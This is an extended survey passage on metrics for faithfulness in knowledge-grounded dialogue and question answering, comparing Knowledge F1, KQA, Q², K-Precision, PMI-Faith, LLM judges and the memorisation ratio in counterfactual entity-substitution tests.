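A second experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how high a model's KF1 can be when the model doesn't know the answer. The experiment used unchanged facts and a different version of KF1, which compares each reply with a text made up of the head entity, the relation and all the tails the knowledge graph lists for that pair. They also recorded how often a reply contained at least one of these tails ("string matching") and applied their own question-answering test, Knowledge-verifying Question Answering (KQA).

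| System | KF1, all answers | String matching | KQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small without knowledge | 13.80 | 13.03 | 12.25 |
| T5-small with random facts | 16.29 | 32.71 | 31.72 |
| SURGE, semi-supervised | 21.87 | 55.79 | 51.00 |
| Human replies | 28.62 | 85.75 | 93.30 |

The model without knowledge reached almost half of the human KF1, though it named an accepted answer less than a sixth as often as the humans did. Much of its score must therefore have come from words in the head and the relation. KF1 ranks the four rows in the same order as the other two measures, but it greatly understates the gaps between them.

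The human score is only 28.62 partly because the reference text lists every acceptable answer. If the graph lists Herman Melville, Norman Corwin and Ray Bradbury as authors of works called Moby Dick, the reference has ten words. "Moby Dick was written by Herman Melville" then scores 12/17, or 0.71. It would score 0.92 if Melville were the only author listed. A person who gives one correct answer therefore loses points for every other correct answer they leave out. The human score and the 27.58 that SURGE scored on changed triples were calculated against different reference texts, so their closeness doesn't show that the model was almost as good as a person.

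Kang and colleagues acknowledge that KF1 depends on the length of the reply and of the candidate answers. String matching is too strict, since it misses a reply that gives only part of a name, such as "Melville" alone. They offer KQA to avoid both problems.

### Comparing answers instead of words

Kang and colleagues built KQA from dialogues in which the graph links an entity mentioned earlier to one in the human reply. The head and relation of the triple linking them serve as the question, and every tail the graph lists for that pair is an accepted answer. They then trained BERT, a language model that doesn't generate text, to mark the answer in the dialogue. A new reply passed if BERT, given the dialogue followed by the reply, marked an accepted answer. Long, chatty replies are therefore not penalised as long as BERT finds the name.

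KQA's roughly 200,000 training examples included some in which Kang and colleagues had replaced the tail in both the triple and the reply. This should make KQA better suited to changed facts than an ordinary question-answering model, because BERT had to learn to mark the name in the text even when it was false. A researcher could use KQA in the changed-fact test by counting only the substitute as correct. It would still extract a name from a sentence in which that name is rejected, a fault that Sheikhi and colleagues found.

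The human evidence for KQA is modest. Kang and colleagues asked 46 people to rate a sample of replies for informativeness, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with KQA. Part of the disagreement may arise because the raters judged whether a reply contained correct and sufficient information, while KQA checks a single entity.

KQA needs a knowledge graph and a human reply to supply its questions. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, avoid this by generating the questions from the model's own reply. The method has four steps:

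1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, and a language model writes a question to which each of them is the answer.
2. A question-answering model tries to answer each question from the reply. The program discards the question if the answer is not the phrase it started from, and also discards questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", to leave out opinions.
3. The same model answers the remaining questions from the supplied knowledge, or reports that the knowledge has no answer.
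4. Another model compares the two answers. A question scores 1 if the answers match or the knowledge entails the reply's answer, and 0 if they conflict or the knowledge has no answer. In unclear cases, its score is the word overlap between the two answers. The score of the reply is the average over its questions.

For the reply "Moby Dick was written by Herman Melville", one question might be "Who wrote Moby Dick?" The changed triple gives the answer "Jane Austen", not "Herman Melville", so the question scores 0. Another might be "What did Herman Melville write?" The triple doesn't answer this, so it also scores 0. The title accounts for much of the reply's KF1 but adds nothing to this score. If the question-answering model wrongly marked "Moby Dick" as the answer to the second question, the reply would score 0.5, which is still below its KF1.

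Q² works less well on conversation. The chatty reply that names Austen calls the book "it", and a question like "Who is it by?" is hard to answer from the triple without knowing what "it" refers to. Honovich and colleagues report that such pronouns can leave a reply with no valid questions. When that happens, they compare the whole reply with the knowledge in a single step. About 20% of randomly chosen replies had no valid question. Opinions also sometimes get past the filter. One reply correctly placed purple between red and blue but also called it "my favorite color". Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took the favourite colour as the answer, and lowered the score because the answer from the knowledge was different.

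### How well these scores agree with people

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² and several other scores, including KF1 (the F1 overlap between reply and knowledge), on 1,088 replies from two dialogue systems. They had labelled each reply by hand as consistent or inconsistent with the knowledge. For one system, dodecaDialogue, KF1 averaged 0.43 on consistent replies and 0.30 on inconsistent ones, while Q² averaged 0.70 and 0.24. Both scores were higher on average for consistent replies, but the two KF1 averages are so close that many individual replies must fall on the wrong side of a dividing line. Q², with its dividing line at 0.5, still classified only 77.3% of the replies correctly.

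KF1 did better at ranking whole systems. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems by drawing replies from a common pool, so that 5% to 25% of each system's replies were inconsistent. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.98 for Q² and 0.88 for KF1. However, the pool came from just two models answering the same set of messages, so the simulated systems hardly differed in length or style. One would expect KF1 to work in these conditions. Real systems often differ in how much they say, so the correlation would probably be lower for them.

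BEGIN, the benchmark from Dziri and colleagues' *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, contains a wider range of replies, about 12,000 in all, from four models trained on three datasets. Three people labelled each reply as fully supported by the knowledge, not fully supported, or generic, such as "I don't know about that". About 70% were not fully supported. The researchers compared eight automatic scores, including word-overlap F1 and Q², with these labels.

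They also sorted the replies by the length of the passages each had copied from the knowledge. Every score was higher on average for unsupported replies that copied long passages than for supported replies that paraphrased. The three replies about Moby Dick follow the same pattern, since the one that names Melville takes most of its wording from the triple and the chatty one takes very little. Among the replies that paraphrased, only Q² still separated the supported from the unsupported. Generic replies scored below unsupported ones on the overlap measures, even though an honest "I don't know" is usually better than an invented fact.

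The scores also worked less well when the knowledge was long. On CMU_DoG and on TopicalChat, where the knowledge averages 271 words, supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. A model trained to sort replies into the three categories did no better than the simpler methods' results might suggest, with a classification F1 of at most 46 out of 100.

One way to handle long knowledge texts is to drop recall from the score. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) proposes Knowledge Precision (K-Precision), the share of the words in the response that appear in the knowledge. The 15-word reply copied from a 215-word section scores 0.13 on KF1 but 1.0 on K-Precision, because all of its words appear in the section. In the paper's tests, K-Precision agreed with human judgements of faithfulness better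 than any other word-overlap score. However, it is easy to exploit, because any passage copied from the knowledge scores 1.0, whether or not it answers the question.

Adlakha and colleagues also show that ordinary F1 can penalise correct answers for being long. When asked where the band One Direction are from, a model that replies "One Direction are from London, England" scores only 0.5 against the reference answer "London, England". People judged 961 of 1,200 answers from four models to be correct, but the median F1 of those correct answers was 0.33. Modern chat models tend to give long answers, and KF1 probably also undervalues such answers when the supplied knowledge is a six-word triple.

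K-Precision doesn't solve this problem. It gives the reply that names Melville 0.57 and the chatty reply that names Austen 0.20, a wider relative gap than with KF1. Another variant, K-F1++, removes from the response any words that appear in the user's question. If the user asked "Who wrote Moby Dick?", the title would no longer count, and the score of the reply that names Melville would fall from 0.62 to 0.36, which is better but still higher than the chatty reply's 0.29. Adlakha and colleagues found that K-F1++ did not correlate well with human judgements.

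### Measuring the effect of the knowledge on the reply

Overlap scores and question-answering scores all compare two finished texts, so none of them can show whether the model would have written the same reply without the knowledge. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) proposes a score, PMI-Faith, that makes this comparison directly. For a response *r*, a document *d* and a dialogue history *h*, it is

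PMI-Faith = log [ *P*(*r* | *d*, *h*) / *P*(*r* | *h*) ]

Pointwise mutual information is a standard measure of how much one event changes the probability of another. Here it uses the ratio of the response's probability when a language model has the document to its probability when the model has only the dialogue.

Suppose a model gives the reply "Jane Austen" a probability of 0.9 with the changed triple and 0.001 without it. The score is log 900, or about 6.8. If the probability of "Herman Melville" falls from 0.9 without the triple to 0.05 with it, that reply scores about −2.9. This score removes the main fault of KF1, because words the model would have written anyway, such as the title of the book under discussion, have about the same probability in both cases and so add almost nothing.

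PMI-Faith has a different weakness with true facts. If the model has already memorised who wrote Moby Dick, the correct triple hardly changes the probability of "Herman Melville", so this faithful reply scores close to 0, about the same as a reply unrelated to the triple. A low score can therefore mean either that the reply is unfaithful or that the model had already memorised the fact. Changing the tail to "Jane Austen" removes this ambiguity if the model has not memorised any link between her and the novel, so PMI-Faith would suit the changed-fact test better than it suits ordinary use.

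However, PMI-Faith measures whether the knowledge made the reply more likely, not whether the two agree. The reply "Jane Austen certainly didn't write Moby Dick" is also much more likely after a triple that says she did, so it would get a high score despite contradicting its input. The method also needs a model's probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide.

### Language models as judges

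Another option is to ask a large language model whether the reply agrees with the knowledge. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared such a judge with older scores on replies already labelled for hallucination. The judge, a small, cheap model called gpt-4o-mini, had an average agreement with the labels of 0.74 over five sets of replies, compared with 0.68 for Q² and 0.65 for a version of BERTScore, which matches words by meaning instead of spelling. On replies based on OpenDialKG, the dataset used for SURGE, the judge again reached 0.74, while Q² fell to 0.54. The researchers also calculated KF1 but did not report how well it agreed with the labels.

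These averages are not strictly comparable. The judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, so its figure is a classification F1, while the figure for each graded score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. When Kulkarni and colleagues converted the graded scores to verdicts and used classification F1 throughout, the judge stayed at 0.74 and Q² dropped to 0.57. They chose the threshold for each graded score to maximise its F1 on the same data, which should have favoured those scores, so the judge's advantage is probably real. *HalluScan* (2026), a newer benchmark for hallucination detectors, sets the threshold on separate validation data. Its main measure, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

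High agreement can also be misleading. On one set of 2,950 replies, a trained consistency score labelled all but one as hallucinations and still reached an F1 of 0.75, because most of them were. On the OpenDialKG replies, where hallucinated and sound responses were equally common, it did worse than chance. The hallucinated responses in that set were generated deliberately with ChatGPT, and a judge might recognise some of them by their style, so the judge's score of 0.74 there may not carry over to errors that models make unprompted.

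The judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues asked it to choose between five descriptions of how the reply related to the knowledge. They counted the reply as a hallucination if the chosen description was that it conflicted with the knowledge, or that it contained everything in the knowledge and more. A judge with these instructions might well class the chatty reply about Jane Austen as a hallucination, because the triple doesn't mention reading the book at school. That would be correct by their definition, but the changed-fact test only checks whether the reply asserts that Austen wrote the book. Newer judges are more capable than gpt-4o-mini, but they also depend on their instructions, as Valjakka and colleagues' relabelling experiment with GPT-5.4 showed.

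Like a detector trained on FADE, a judge may rely on its own memory and reject a name that the false triple supports. Verdicts on false triples vary with the choice of judge. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking questions whose answer is a name or a date. A program can then count the answers that give the substitute and those that give the original, and calculate the memorisation ratio, which is the share that come from memory.

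## Counting old and new answers: entity substitution in question answering

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed a version of the test that counts both substitute and original answers. The model receives a question and a passage instead of a dialogue and a triple, and it answers with a name, number or date instead of a conversational reply. One question is who the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declares war on Germany in April 1917, and the changed passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that still answers "Germany" has almost certainly used its memory.

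### How the substitution works

Each example consists of a question *q*, an answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. A program replaces every mention of *a* in the passage with a different entity *a*′, which becomes the new correct answer. The question stays the same. The program uses only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.

Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of replacement. For the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", the original answer is Saint Peter.

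| Kind | Source of the new entity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type in the dataset | The United Nations |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter |

Corpus substitution is the standard form. Alias substitution creates no conflict, so it shows how far a mere change of wording disturbs the model.

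The researchers also checked by hand how readable the changed passages were. After corpus substitution, 84% were still grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When people marked the answer to the question in a changed passage, they chose the substitute 82% of the time. Even a model that always follows the passage might therefore miss some substitutes.

The main models were versions of T5, the same family as the T5-small model used in SURGE. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further) for this task on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, or NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles. They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the unchanged passage. If the model fails on one of these questions with the changed passage, the change is the likely cause. However, this selection doesn't show that the model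 remembered the answer, because it could have read it in the unchanged passage.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues sorted the answers to the changed passages into original, substitute and other. They used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as the expected one, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

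*M*ᴿ = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

A ratio of 0 means that the model never gave the original, and a ratio of 1 means that it never gave the substitute. The "other" answers don't enter the formula, which can make the ratio misleading. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions:

| Model | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 600 | 250 | 20% |
| B | 5 | 95 | 900 | 5% |

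Model B has the better ratio, but it gives the substitute in fewer than one case in ten, compared with six in ten for model A. For most of the changed passages, model B gives neither the old answer nor the substitute. Its ratio is also less certain, because it is based on 100 answers instead of 750.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found something similar in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, when they repeated the test with models that read many passages. One model, trained with 50 passages per question, gave the substitute 82.0% of the time when it received one changed passage and 50.4% when it received 50. The share of "other" answers rose from about 18% to 48%, but the ratio rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The two runs used somewhat different questions, since each kept only those the model had first answered correctly, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

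Longpre and colleagues examined 40 "other" answers produced after corpus substitution. Three were the original answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were the substitute in different words. Another five were different correct answers from the passage, and seven were unrelated text from it. In 19 cases, almost half, the model gave an answer that wasn't in the passage. For example, when the passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". These answers depart from the supplied knowledge as much as the original answer would, so the ratio understates how often a model fails to follow its input.

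The strictness of exact match probably matters less. Chen and colleagues report that the earlier study found 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers on Natural Questions, a ratio of 27%. If the 40 examples are typical, counting the reworded answers in the right groups would raise the ratio only to about 28%.

### What affected the ratio in models of 2021

Longpre and colleagues tested 2021-era models that had at most 11 billion parameters and read one passage at a time. The models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and they gave the original answer in up to 20%. Those trained on NewsQA gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

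Much of this memory came from fine-tuning. The ratio was much higher for training questions, and for new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, than for questions with new answers. For one model, it was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on questions with new answers. The test is therefore a weaker measure of what these models remembered from their general training.

Larger models relied more on memory. When the question or its answer appeared in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for T5-small to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version. SURGE used T5-small, so its KF1 results come from the model size least likely to answer from memory when a supplied fact was changed.

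Longpre and colleagues also found that the ratio rose when they trained T5 on passages the retriever had ranked lower, fewer of which contained the answer. This makes sense, because a model that often receives useless passages can only reduce its training loss by memorising the answers. Training on gold passages, which always contain the answer, brought the ratio close to its minimum. These results support the idea that semi-supervised training raised SURGE's KF1 by giving the model more relevant facts to learn from.

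Some types of answer were harder to override. When a name replaced a date or a number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. This figure is from a chart of memorisation ratios, so it probably leaves out "other" answers. Keeping the original is also reasonable here, since "Mary Quant" can't answer a question about a year. When the substitute was of the right type, the names of popular people displaced the original more easily than those of obscure people, but again only on questions close to the training data.

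A model that can only copy a span of text from the passage had a ratio near zero, because the original answer was no longer in the passage. But on questions it had answered correctly before the change, it still gave "other" answers at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA.

Longpre and colleagues then added passages with corpus substitutions to the training data, enlarging it by about a quarter. The table gives the ratio, and the accuracy with unchanged passages, before and after this training.

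| Questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match, unchanged passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, answers in training set | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, answers not in training set | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The lower ratios alone would be weak evidence of better reading, because the model was trained on the same kind of substitution used in the test. The higher accuracy on unchanged passages with unfamiliar answers is stronger evidence. Accuracy fell on the training questions, where memory had been most useful.

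### Changing only some of the passages

Real searches often return passages that disagree. Chen and colleagues studied this with Fusion-in-Decoder, a model based on T5 that reads up to 100 passages together. Their questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions.

They first replaced the answer in every passage. The model that trained and answered with 100 passages had a ratio of 3.6% on NQ-Open and 8.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 14.1% and 34.8% for the version that used one passage. Training seems to account for most of this difference, because the 100-passage model had a ratio of 1.5% on NQ-Open when it received a single passage. During its training, the answer was in at least one passage for about 89% of questions, compared with 49% for the one-passage version. This fits what Longpre and colleagues found about retrieval quality.

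Chen and colleagues then changed only a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the passages that contained the answer. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages did so for NQ-Open. These are the results for a subset of NQ-Open, with the ratios calculated from the two shares:

| Passages changed | Original | Substitute | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 92% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 68% |
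| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 39% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 4% |

When half the passages supported the original answer and half supported the substitute, the model chose the original about twice as often, and almost four times as often on TriviaQA (59% against 15%). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memory when the passages disagree. Another possible explanation is that the original still fitted the rest of each passage better. In either case, once some passages contain the original, the ratio no longer measures memory alone, because a model can also find the original there. The 92% in the first row mostly reflects the three quarters of passages that still supported the original.

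Replacing the answer in the highest-ranked 25% of passages changed the model's answer for about 30% of questions, compared with 8% for a random 25%. The model therefore relied mainly on a few passages, so counting passages makes the evidence look more evenly split than it was.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a 2023 study of early chat models, reports a similar preference. When GPT-4 had one text supporting its remembered answer and one supporting a different answer, its memorisation ratio was 65.4%. When both texts supported the different answer, the ratio was 8.9%.

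Chen and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less confident when its passages disagree, by comparing the probability it gave to its answer before and after the change. On NQ-Open, confidence fell for 48% of questions with a quarter of the passages changed and for 52% with all of them changed, about what chance would produce. Scores from a separate program, trained to predict whether the answer was correct, did little better, falling for 56% to 57% of questions. On TriviaQA, the model's own confidence fell more often, for 62% to 74% of questions. These figures show how often confidence fell, not by how much, but on NQ-Open at least, a fall in confidence gives a user little warning of a conflict.

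### Newer models on the same kind of question

Newer models still have trouble with substituted answers. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models of up to 14 billion parameters on NQ-Swap, a set of questions made with the method of Longpre and colleagues. The models' average word-overlap F1 was 56.9 against the substitute answer when the passages were changed, and 76.0 against the true answer when they were not. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 46.4 with changed passages and 79.4 with unchanged ones. These scores don't show how much of the loss came from original answers and how much from "other" ones.

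Some researchers avoid "other" answers by comparing only the probabilities that a model gives to the original and the substitute. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B preferred the substitute in 88% of NQ-Swap examples. The model wouldn't necessarily write the substitute that often, because it might write something else entirely. Fouilhé and colleagues compared this method with letting models write an answer freely. Across 31 models, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.98 for how often a model preferred the memorised answer, but 0.73 for how often it preferred the supplied one. Fouilhé's team attributes the difference mainly to answers that were neither memorised nor supplied.

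Larger models also tended to give a higher share of memorised answers in these tests (rank correlation 0.53), though this varied widely between model families. The wording of the prompt could matter even more. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt was a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt began "Of course, the capital of". A memorisation ratio therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt.

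### Comparing the ratio with Knowledge F1

The ratio depends only on which entity the model names, while KF1 measures word overlap with the whole supplied fact. The next table applies both methods to replies about the changed triple "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen".

| Reply | Sorted by exact match | Sorted by meaning | KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | Substitute | Substitute | 0.50 |
| Herman Melville | Original | Original | 0 |
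| Moby Dick was written by Herman Melville | Other | Original | 0.62 |
| I think it is by Jane Austen, and I really loved reading it at school | Other | Substitute | 0.29 |
| People credit Jane Austen, but Herman Melville wrote Moby Dick | Other | Original | 0.50 |
| I'm not sure who wrote that one | Other | Neither | 0 |

Exact match classifies both short answers correctly. KF1 also ranks them correctly, but "Jane Austen" gets only half the maximum score because a short answer omits the title and the relation. The ratio is therefore better for short answers.

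When replies are full sentences, exact match counts them all as "other", so the ratio can't be calculated. KF1 at least gives each sentence a score. Searching each reply for the names would classify more of them, but the fifth reply contains both. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* avoided this by having models choose between the original, the substitute and "uncertain". That works for questions, but a dialogue model has to write its own reply.

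To calculate the ratio, a researcher needs to know the original answer, the substitute and their common aliases, and the prompt has to call for one of the two answers. KF1 requires only the reply and the supplied knowledge, so it can score replies based on a whole sentence or passage, where a good reply may use several details or leave out the changed one. However, a KF1 of 0.5 doesn't show which details the reply used or whether the rest came from memory.

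Neither score accounts for whether the model had memorised the original answer. If it hadn't, it can't produce that answer, so its ratio will be near zero however well or badly it uses the triple. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes this problem for questions with low ratios.

### Reporting both scores for dialogue

Reporting both scores for the same replies would reveal differences between models that can't be seen from either score alone. Suppose three models each write 100 replies to the changed triple. Model A always writes "Moby Dick was written by Jane Austen". Model B writes this half the time and otherwise says it isn't sure. Model C credits Melville in the short form half the time and otherwise gives the chatty reply about Austen.

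| Model | Substitute | Original | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Average KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0.46 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0.45 |

A and B have the same ratio, although B ignores the fact half the time. Only C contradicts the fact, but its KF1 is almost the same as B's.

One could sort real dialogue replies by whether they assert the substitute, the original, both or neither. A report would then give all four shares, the ratio and the number of replies it is based on, along with the average KF1 and reply length for each group. The "both" group needs its own count because it can be large. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a small model on changed triples. For 37.2% of the facts it had known before, the model then gave both the true and the changed answer, a larger share than for either answer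 alone. The researchers used several prompts for each fact, so the two answers may have come from different replies.

The most useful KF1 figure would be the difference between a reply's score against the changed triple and its score against the original. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for answers in Bangla, measuring how close each one is in meaning to the supplied answer and to the memorised one.

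Sorting thousands of replies by hand is slow, but a language model can sort them unreliably. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to mark answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes swapped for a false one. On PopQA, a set of questions made from triples, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.0% to 70.9%, but GPT-5's only from 99.7% to 99.3%. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. In the dialogue test, asking the judge which author a reply names, rather than whether the reply is correct, might reduce this error. People could also check a sample from each group.

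## Whether the model has a memory to resist, and whether the changed fact is believable

Replacing Herman Melville with Jane Austen creates a conflict only if the model remembers who wrote Moby Dick. Kang and colleagues changed the tail entities to make sure the replies came from the supplied knowledge and not from training. This test makes sense only if T5-small remembered the original facts.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that T5-small had memorised few of the facts. When it was given only the dialogue, 12.25% of its replies passed their question-answering test, KQA. BART-base, which has 220 million parameters to T5-small's 60 million, passed 31.17% of the time without supplied facts. Kang and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models store more facts, but their changed-fact scores come from T5-small.

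A model can follow most of the changed facts even if its input never overrides its memory. For example, a model might always answer from memory when it knows a fact and copy the supplied tail when it doesn't. If it remembered 12.25% of the facts, it would give the substitute for about 88 of every 100 changed triples. If it remembered facts at BART-base's rate, it would do so for about 69.

The 12.25% figure is a rough estimate of how much T5-small had memorised. It could be too high, because KQA accepts any tail listed in the graph, so some lucky guesses pass. It could also be too low, because a reply such as "I loved that film" fails the test even if the model has memorised the director. T5-small may also have memorised some of the facts recently, because it had trained on other dialogues from the same dataset. The dialogues were split at random, so the same popular films probably appeared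 in both the training and the test dialogues.

### Finding out what a model remembers

The simplest method is a no-knowledge run, in which the researcher asks the question without supplying any facts. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* did this with eight models on PopQA. GPT-4 answered 50.8% of the questions correctly and 48.7% wrongly, and declined the rest. Llama2-7B answered 24.1% correctly and the rest wrongly.

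The researchers kept the wrong answers, because a model can store a false fact as well as a true one. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the model remembered Martin Ransohoff, but the true answer is Otto Preminger. If a researcher replaced Preminger with a third name and the model still said Ransohoff, the answer would have come from memory. But if only the original and substitute answers were counted, Ransohoff would be classed as "other" and would not be included in the memorisation ratio.

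A single answer may also be a guess. To filter out guesses, the researchers had each model write a short background passage for its answer, then asked the question again with that passage supplied. GPT-4 changed its answer for 3.9% of the PopQA questions and Vicuna-33B for 16.6%. The researchers discarded these questions because they judged that the model had no firm memory of the answer.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, drew *n* answers to each question and counted the number correct, *m*. They treated a fact as unknown if *m*/*n* was 0 and as known if it was above a chosen threshold, and left out the facts in between. With few samples, a score of 0 is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the fact. A model that gives the right answer one time in ten will miss it in all ten samples with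 probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 50 samples, the probability falls to about 0.005.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also show that its memory is unstable, even if the correct answer is unknown. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. If a model says "Melville" eight times and "Hawthorne" twice, the entropy is about 0.50. If it gives Melville's name in ten different forms, the entropy is 0. A model that always names the same wrong author also scores 0, as it should, because its memory is stable but false.

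A third method needs only one run. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, recorded the probability of the model's answer when it had no document. This measures confidence on a scale instead of dividing facts into known and unknown, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It can also underestimate the model's confidence in an answer that could be worded in several ways, such as "Melville" and "Herman Melville".

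Once researchers have identified which facts a model has memorised, they can change only those. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on questions and answers, then tested it on some of the same questions. They kept only the questions it answered in exactly the expected words, which were 593 from a general-knowledge dataset and 637 from Natural Questions. On the general-knowledge questions, 12% to 13% of answers matched exactly, but 25% to 30% named the right entity, so the filter dropped about half of the facts the model had memorised. The selected set is still sound, because the model can recall every fact in it, but the rejected facts can't be assumed to be missing from its memory.

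In the dialogue test, a researcher could turn each gold triple into a direct question, such as "Who wrote Moby Dick?", and sample several answers from the model before changing the tail. The researcher could then report results for known and unknown facts separately, because an average over both depends mainly on how many of the facts the model happened to know. If the model named the substitute for 90% of unknown facts and 60% of known ones, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how often it relied on memory instead of the supplied fact.

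### Does a stronger memory make a model harder to persuade?

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* proposes two scores to answer this. The persuasion score measures how much a particular text changes the probabilities of a model's answers. For a text *c* and a question *q*, it is

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) ]

The sum covers all possible answers *a*. The logarithm is the same comparison that PMI-Faith makes for a single reply, and the persuasion score averages it over all the answers the model might give. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of many different texts for the same question:

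χ(*q*) = Σ꜀ *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*)

A susceptibility of 0 means that no text changes the model's answers. The highest possible value is the entropy of the answers, reached when the text fully determines the answer.

Suppose a model with no text to read gives Melville a probability of 0.9, Austen 0.001 and everyone else 0.099 in total. After reading the changed triple, it gives Melville 0.05, Austen 0.9 and everyone else 0.05. If we treat "everyone else" as one answer, the persuasion score is about 5.9. The score would be the same if a triple naming Austen had moved the model to Charles Dickens by the same amount, because the formula measures the size of the change and not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a targeted score, which measures how far a text moves the model's answers towards a chosen set of probabilities. For a changed-fact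 test, the natural target would be the substitute, here Austen.

The original study used 122 relations from the YAGO knowledge graph, such as a country's official language. For each relation, the researchers took 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent another 50. They put short statements before the questions and measured the effect on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. If memory makes models resist new information, the real entities should have lower susceptibility than the invented ones.

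For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, this difference was significant for 73 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. It generally grew with model size. The 70-million-parameter model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it was too small to remember much about the real entities. This adds to the suspicion that T5-small, which is slightly smaller, had little memory to resist, although its design and training are different.

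Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could also count how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer. More frequent pairs tended to have lower susceptibility, but the correlation was only −0.23. Frequent pairs were rarely very susceptible, while rare pairs varied widely. Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a particular model remembers. The susceptibility scores are also approximate, because the researchers looked only at the next word or piece of a word, and two names can begin with the same piece.

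Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured confidence directly, as the probability a model gave its answer without the supplied document. In all six of their question sets, models followed the document less often when that probability was higher. For every 10-point rise in the probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the question set. Going from almost no confidence to near certainty would therefore lower the share by roughly 10 to 45 points, enough to change a model's score considerably if the test contains more well-known facts.

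### Substitutes that spoil the test

Even if the model remembers the original fact, a badly chosen substitute, such as one of the wrong type, can make the result hard to interpret. One changed fact in the study by Zhang and colleagues reads "Heinz Hohner nationality is French Navy". The researchers picked the substitute from other answers to the same kind of question, which should have prevented this, but at least one of those answers was evidently not a nationality. One version of their model repeated "French Navy", and another answered "France". A strict count would treat "France" as a failure because it is not in the supplied text, although it is a sensible reading of the nonsensical fact.

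A substitute can also clash with the rest of the text. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, the researchers changed only the city's name in a sentence about Washington, D.C., producing "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Asked for the capital of the United States, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. It may have answered from memory, but the mention of the monument was also evidence for that answer.

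Finally, a changed fact can be true by accident. In one triple that SURGE retrieved, Adam Brown starred in *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*. Replacing Brown with Martin Freeman, who played Bilbo Baggins, would produce another true and probably better-known fact. If a model then named Freeman, it might be using its memory, but the test would count the answer as following the input.

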